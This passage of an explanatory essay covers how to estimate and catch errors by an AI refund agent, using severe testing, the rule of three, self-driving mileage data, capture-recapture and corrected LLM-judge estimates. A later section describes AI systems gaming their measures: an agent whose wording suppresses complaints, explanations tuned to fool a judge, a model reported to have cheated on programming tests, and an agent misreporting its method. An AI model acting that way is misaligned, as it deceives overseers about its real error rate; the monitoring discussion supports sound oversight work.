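| 30 days | 6,013 | 37 |

If effects are visible at once, the agent does no more damage before the alarm than the clerk does, although it works 250 times as fast. Speed becomes dangerous only when the effects are late, because it multiplies the errors made during the wait. The same kind of delay bankrupted the owner of Wiener's bottle factory. Shortening the delay helps more than slowing the agent. Running the agent at half speed would prevent about half of the 6,013 errors, whereas learning of reversals after one day instead of 30 would prevent 96 per cent of them and keep the agent fast.

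The shop can shorten the delay by having people recheck a random sample of decisions on the day the agent makes them. If five clerks check 400 decisions a day between them, they reach 1,280 in 3.2 days. By then the agent has made about 640 extra errors instead of 6,000. Checking only 43 a day would take about 30 days, which is no faster than waiting for the reversals. A staged release also helps, because an agent that handles a tenth of the claims makes about 600 extra errors in 30 days.

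Even with quick checks, the shop still needs the slow ones. The clerks compare each decision with their copy of the rules. If someone has typed 14 days instead of 30 into both their copy and the agent's, the clerks will approve the resulting wrongful refusals, and the shop will find out only when customers complain. Some errors never lead to a complaint or any other visible effect, so the shop has to estimate them.

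## Estimating the errors nobody noticed

If auditors check some of the refund agent's decisions and find no errors, the agent may be making none, or the auditors may be unable to recognise them. For example, the auditors' copy of the rules may contain the same typo as the agent's instructions.

### Whether the check would have found an error

The philosopher Deborah Mayo addresses this problem with the idea of *severe testing*. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) summarises her view that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of finding a flaw. The data are good evidence if the method was very likely to find any flaws and found few or none.

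One way to measure how well a check finds errors is to plant some. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) did this with a language model that was checking data people had copied from documents. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed all 40 cells filled by swapping rows and columns, and it cited page numbers in support of the wrong entries. If one date in five is wrong, approval from such a checker lowers the chance that a given date is wrong only from 20 to about 18 per cent.

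A check can catch most errors of one kind and miss most errors of another. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), a language model found 11 of 27 planted defects. It caught five of the six that involved the names of reporting frameworks, but only one of nine breaches of style conventions and one of five faults in generated code. Fixed, rule-based checks found all 27. That is unsurprising, because a rule written for a known kind of defect should find it, and nobody writes rules for kinds they haven't thought of. People also plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and real errors may be harder to spot.

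*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) raises a more basic difficulty. To judge how severe a test was, we need to know how probable its result would have been if the claim were false, and Mayo gives no general way to calculate this. This is a serious problem for a claim such as "the agent has no unwanted goal", which could be false in countless ways, some of which any given test would miss. It matters much less for a claim about an error rate, where the probability is easy to calculate.

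### The rule of three

Suppose people audit *n* randomly chosen decisions and would recognise any error. If the error rate is *p*, the chance that they find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean audit satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If 3,000 audits find no errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. The refund agent makes 20,000 decisions a day, so it could be making as many as 20 errors a day, or none, because 3/*n* is an upper limit and not an estimate.

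The same clean record supports some claims much better than others.

| True error rate | Errors per day | Chance that 3,000 audits find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 95% |
| 0.05% | 10 | 78% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 26% |
| 0.001% | 0.2 | 3% |

The audits are a severe test of the claim that the agent makes fewer than 20 errors a day, but a poor test of the claim that it makes fewer than two, because an agent that made two would pass about three times out of four. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) states the general principle that a result can be evidence that a discrepancy is absent only if that discrepancy would probably have produced a worse result.

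If the auditors find one error in 3,000, the upper bound rises only from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent, or 32 errors a day. The bound rises more if the auditors miss many errors. If they recognise only 40 per cent of errors and find none, the bound is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 per cent, or 50 errors a day.

The rule also assumes that errors are independent. If they come in bursts, for example on days when a courier changes its date format, 3,000 audits on one ordinary day reveal almost nothing about the bad days. The shop can apply the rule to days instead. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one day in 50 is bad, it needs to audit about 150 days and find no bad ones.

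### Miles without a death

Confirming a very low error rate takes a great many cases. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles this would take for self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

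Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has now driven further than that. It had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Alphabet's chief executive said in October that the total was above 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

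Driving 275 million miles meets the standard only if nobody died. The same calculation gives a required distance of about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. Waymo's comparison with human drivers puts deaths and serious injuries in one category, so it doesn't show whether anyone died. The miles also come from many versions of the software, and a good record for an old version is weaker evidence about a new one.

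The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. The United States had 1.73 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1994, and a self-driving fleet could have shown that it matched that rate by driving about 173 million miles without a death.

More ambitious claims about deaths would take decades to test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate of 1.09 to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Having an 80 per cent chance of showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than people would take 11 billion. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need about 44 and 57 years to drive those distances. Injuries are much more common, so testing for a 20 per cent improvement in reported injuries takes only 161 million miles.

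Waymo gathered its evidence by running a service on public roads, where other people shared the risk. Waiting for proof also carries risk. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that releasing the cars early might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but crashes by immature cars could cause a backlash that stops the industry.

### What two reviewers both missed

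Auditors can estimate how many errors they missed from the overlap between their lists of errors. The method is called *capture-recapture* because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose two reviewers check the same decisions separately. The first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found half of the first reviewer's errors. If she found half of all the errors, then her 30 are half of the total:

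total = 40 × 30/20 = 60.

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so they missed about 10.

*Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a task in which an AI agent had to use the overlap between sources to estimate how many unique documents a collection held. In one attempt, the agent claimed to use capture-recapture, but it only scaled up a small sample and did not use the data that would have identified duplicates.

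The estimate of 60 assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find an error the first reviewer missed as one the first reviewer found. This assumption is false if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 errors when each reviewer finds half of them, for different correlations between what they find.

| Correlation between reviewers | Errors found by at least one | Estimated number missed | Actual number missed |
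|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 700 | 133 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 625 | 42 | 375 |
| 0.8 | 550 | 6 | 450 |

As the reviewers become more alike, they miss more errors, but the method's estimate of missed errors falls. At a correlation of 0.8, the estimate implies that they have found almost all the errors, although 450 remain.

This can happen even when reviewers don't influence each other. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, a language model found 11 of the 27 planted defects, including most of the wrong framework names but few of the style and code defects. If two reviewers each found the same share of each kind of defect as the model did, and luck alone decided which ones, their lists would share about 7.3 defects on average. That gives an estimate of 11 × 11/7.3, or about 17 defects in total, instead of 27.

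This is a serious problem when one model checks another, because language models often make the same errors. If two checking models both read 03/04 as 4 March, the refund agent's misread dates will be on neither list and the estimate will leave them out, so the shop should treat the estimate as a minimum. Pairing a model with a person, or with the record of customers' complaints, will probably work better because they are less likely to miss the same errors.

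Reviewers can also differ too much. If one looks mainly at dates and the other mainly at amounts, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high.

### Correcting many automatic verdicts with a few human ones

A language model can judge all 20,000 of the agent's decisions in a day, while the shop's clerks can check only some of them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that an estimate from the few human labels alone varies a lot by chance, while one from the model's verdicts alone is biased. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both the labels and the verdicts, with the same correction as Zhang and colleagues' monitoring method.

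How much the correction helps depends on the judge. Suppose the agent errs on 1 per cent of claims and people check 1,000 of the day's decisions. Two judges each catch 80 per cent of the agent's errors, but one also flags 0.5 per cent of the correct decisions and the other flags 2 per cent. The second judge agrees with people on about 98 per cent of decisions, but it flags 2.8 per cent of all decisions, so an estimate based only on its flags would be nearly three times the true error rate.

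The table gives each estimate's standard error in percentage points, which is roughly how far the estimate will typically be from the true rate.

| Method | Judge with 0.5% false alarms | Judge with 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| People check 1,000 random decisions, with no judge | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Simple correction | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Correction with the best weight for the judge | 0.23 | 0.28 |
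| People check 200 flagged and 800 unflagged decisions | 0.16 | 0.18 |

With the second judge, the simple correction is less precise than using no judge, because real errors are so rare that the judge's false alarms outnumber them and add more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) presents a more efficient version of the method, with an adjustable weight that limits the influence of a poor judge. This weight is why the third row is better than the second.

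The last row uses the judge only to sort the decisions. People check some from each pile, and the shop weights the two results by the size of the piles. For the second judge, about 28.8 per cent of the flagged decisions and 0.2 per cent of the others are wrong, so the error rate is

0.028 × 28.8 + 0.972 × 0.2 = 1.0 per cent.

This simple method does best in the example because it has people look at far more real errors. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) similarly recommends first using automatic scores to organise a simple human sample, then adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify their full cost. This recommendation covers only the judges and sets of cases in that study. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also proposes spending more human effort on the kinds of case where the model's ratings predict people's ratings poorly.

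Researchers who evaluate AI systems often skip the correction and cite the judge's high agreement with people instead. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that this is unsafe. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding from raw scores in his simulations was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial agreement" would have led a researcher to publish an entirely false result.

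As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. The judges in the example have values of 0.49 and 0.22. His software needs at least 15 human labels to calculate anything.

### When the measure stops following the errors

These methods all assume that some measurement, such as a complaint or a reviewer's verdict, keeps the same relation to real errors. Training can break that relation. The refund agent's reward depended on cases staying closed, so a low number of reopened cases is weak evidence that its decisions are right.

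A system can also influence the measure while it is in use. Suppose the agent makes 200 errors a day and 30 per cent of the affected customers complain, so the shop receives 60 complaints. After further training, the agent makes 300 errors a day, but its refusals sound so final that only 10 per cent of the affected customers complain, and the shop receives 30 complaints. The manager would think that errors had halved, although they had risen by 50 per cent. This can happen without any intent on the agent's part if training rewarded the discouraging wording.

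Programming tests can fail in the same way. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated. Anyone who checked only whether its programs passed the tests could have mistaken the cheating for a good record.

Human labels offer some protection, but only if they are recent. If developers train the agent to satisfy a judge, it may learn to write explanations that the judge accepts even when the decision is wrong. A correction based on older decisions would then be too small. New human labels would reveal the change, unless the explanations also convince people.

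The shop can test for this before it relies on the judge. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies severe testing, in which a claim has to survive attempts to disprove it, to the claim that an algorithm predicts what it is meant to predict. Similarly, the shop could take some wrongful refusals, rewrite the explanations in a more confident tone and show them to the judge again. If the judge approves more of them, it is responding to the tone. The shop should also keep one measure that isn't used in training and that the agent can't affect. For example, it could phone a random sample of refused customers and ask for a photograph of the item.

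People can also distort a measure by choosing which figures to publish. The safety specialist Phil Koopman argues that summary safety figures like Waymo's can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). IIHS researchers found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, but the institute's president says current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

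### More decisions than people can check

Human review is the usual safeguard when automatic measures fail, but reviewers' time doesn't grow with the number of decisions. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output roughly doubled, and people reviewed a smaller share of it. If the review figures apply to the same months as the output figures, the number of pull requests with a reviewer's comment rose only from about 8 to 9 per developer per month, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 2 to 14.

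These figures don't measure what share of the faults reviewers caught. A reviewer can read a change carefully without commenting, and the automated reviewers may have found faults that people would have missed. He and colleagues discuss earlier research which found that pull requests written by AI agents are merged faster than others but accepted less often. People are therefore still rejecting some of the agents' work, though the faster merging could mean that they look less closely or that the accepted changes are simpler.

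Five clerks who check 400 of the refund agent's decisions a day, chosen at random, see 2 per cent of its work. If the agent makes 200 errors a day and the clerks recognise every error they see, they will stop about four. To stop half, the shop would need 125 clerks, half as many as it would need to do the work without the agent. Each clerk would also see fewer than one error a day and might stop looking carefully, so the shop should plant some errors to test whether the clerks catch them.

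Random checks are far more useful for measuring errors. The same five clerks need only eight days to check more than 3,000 decisions, and the rule of three would give the same bound on the error rate if the agent made 20 million decisions a day instead of 20,000. But that bound would then allow a thousand times as many errors.

To stop errors, the clerks need help choosing which decisions to check. The judge with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 556 decisions a day, including 160 of the 200 errors, and seven clerks could check them all. The other 40 errors would still reach customers, and the shop would learn of them only if people also checked some of the decisions the judge had approved.
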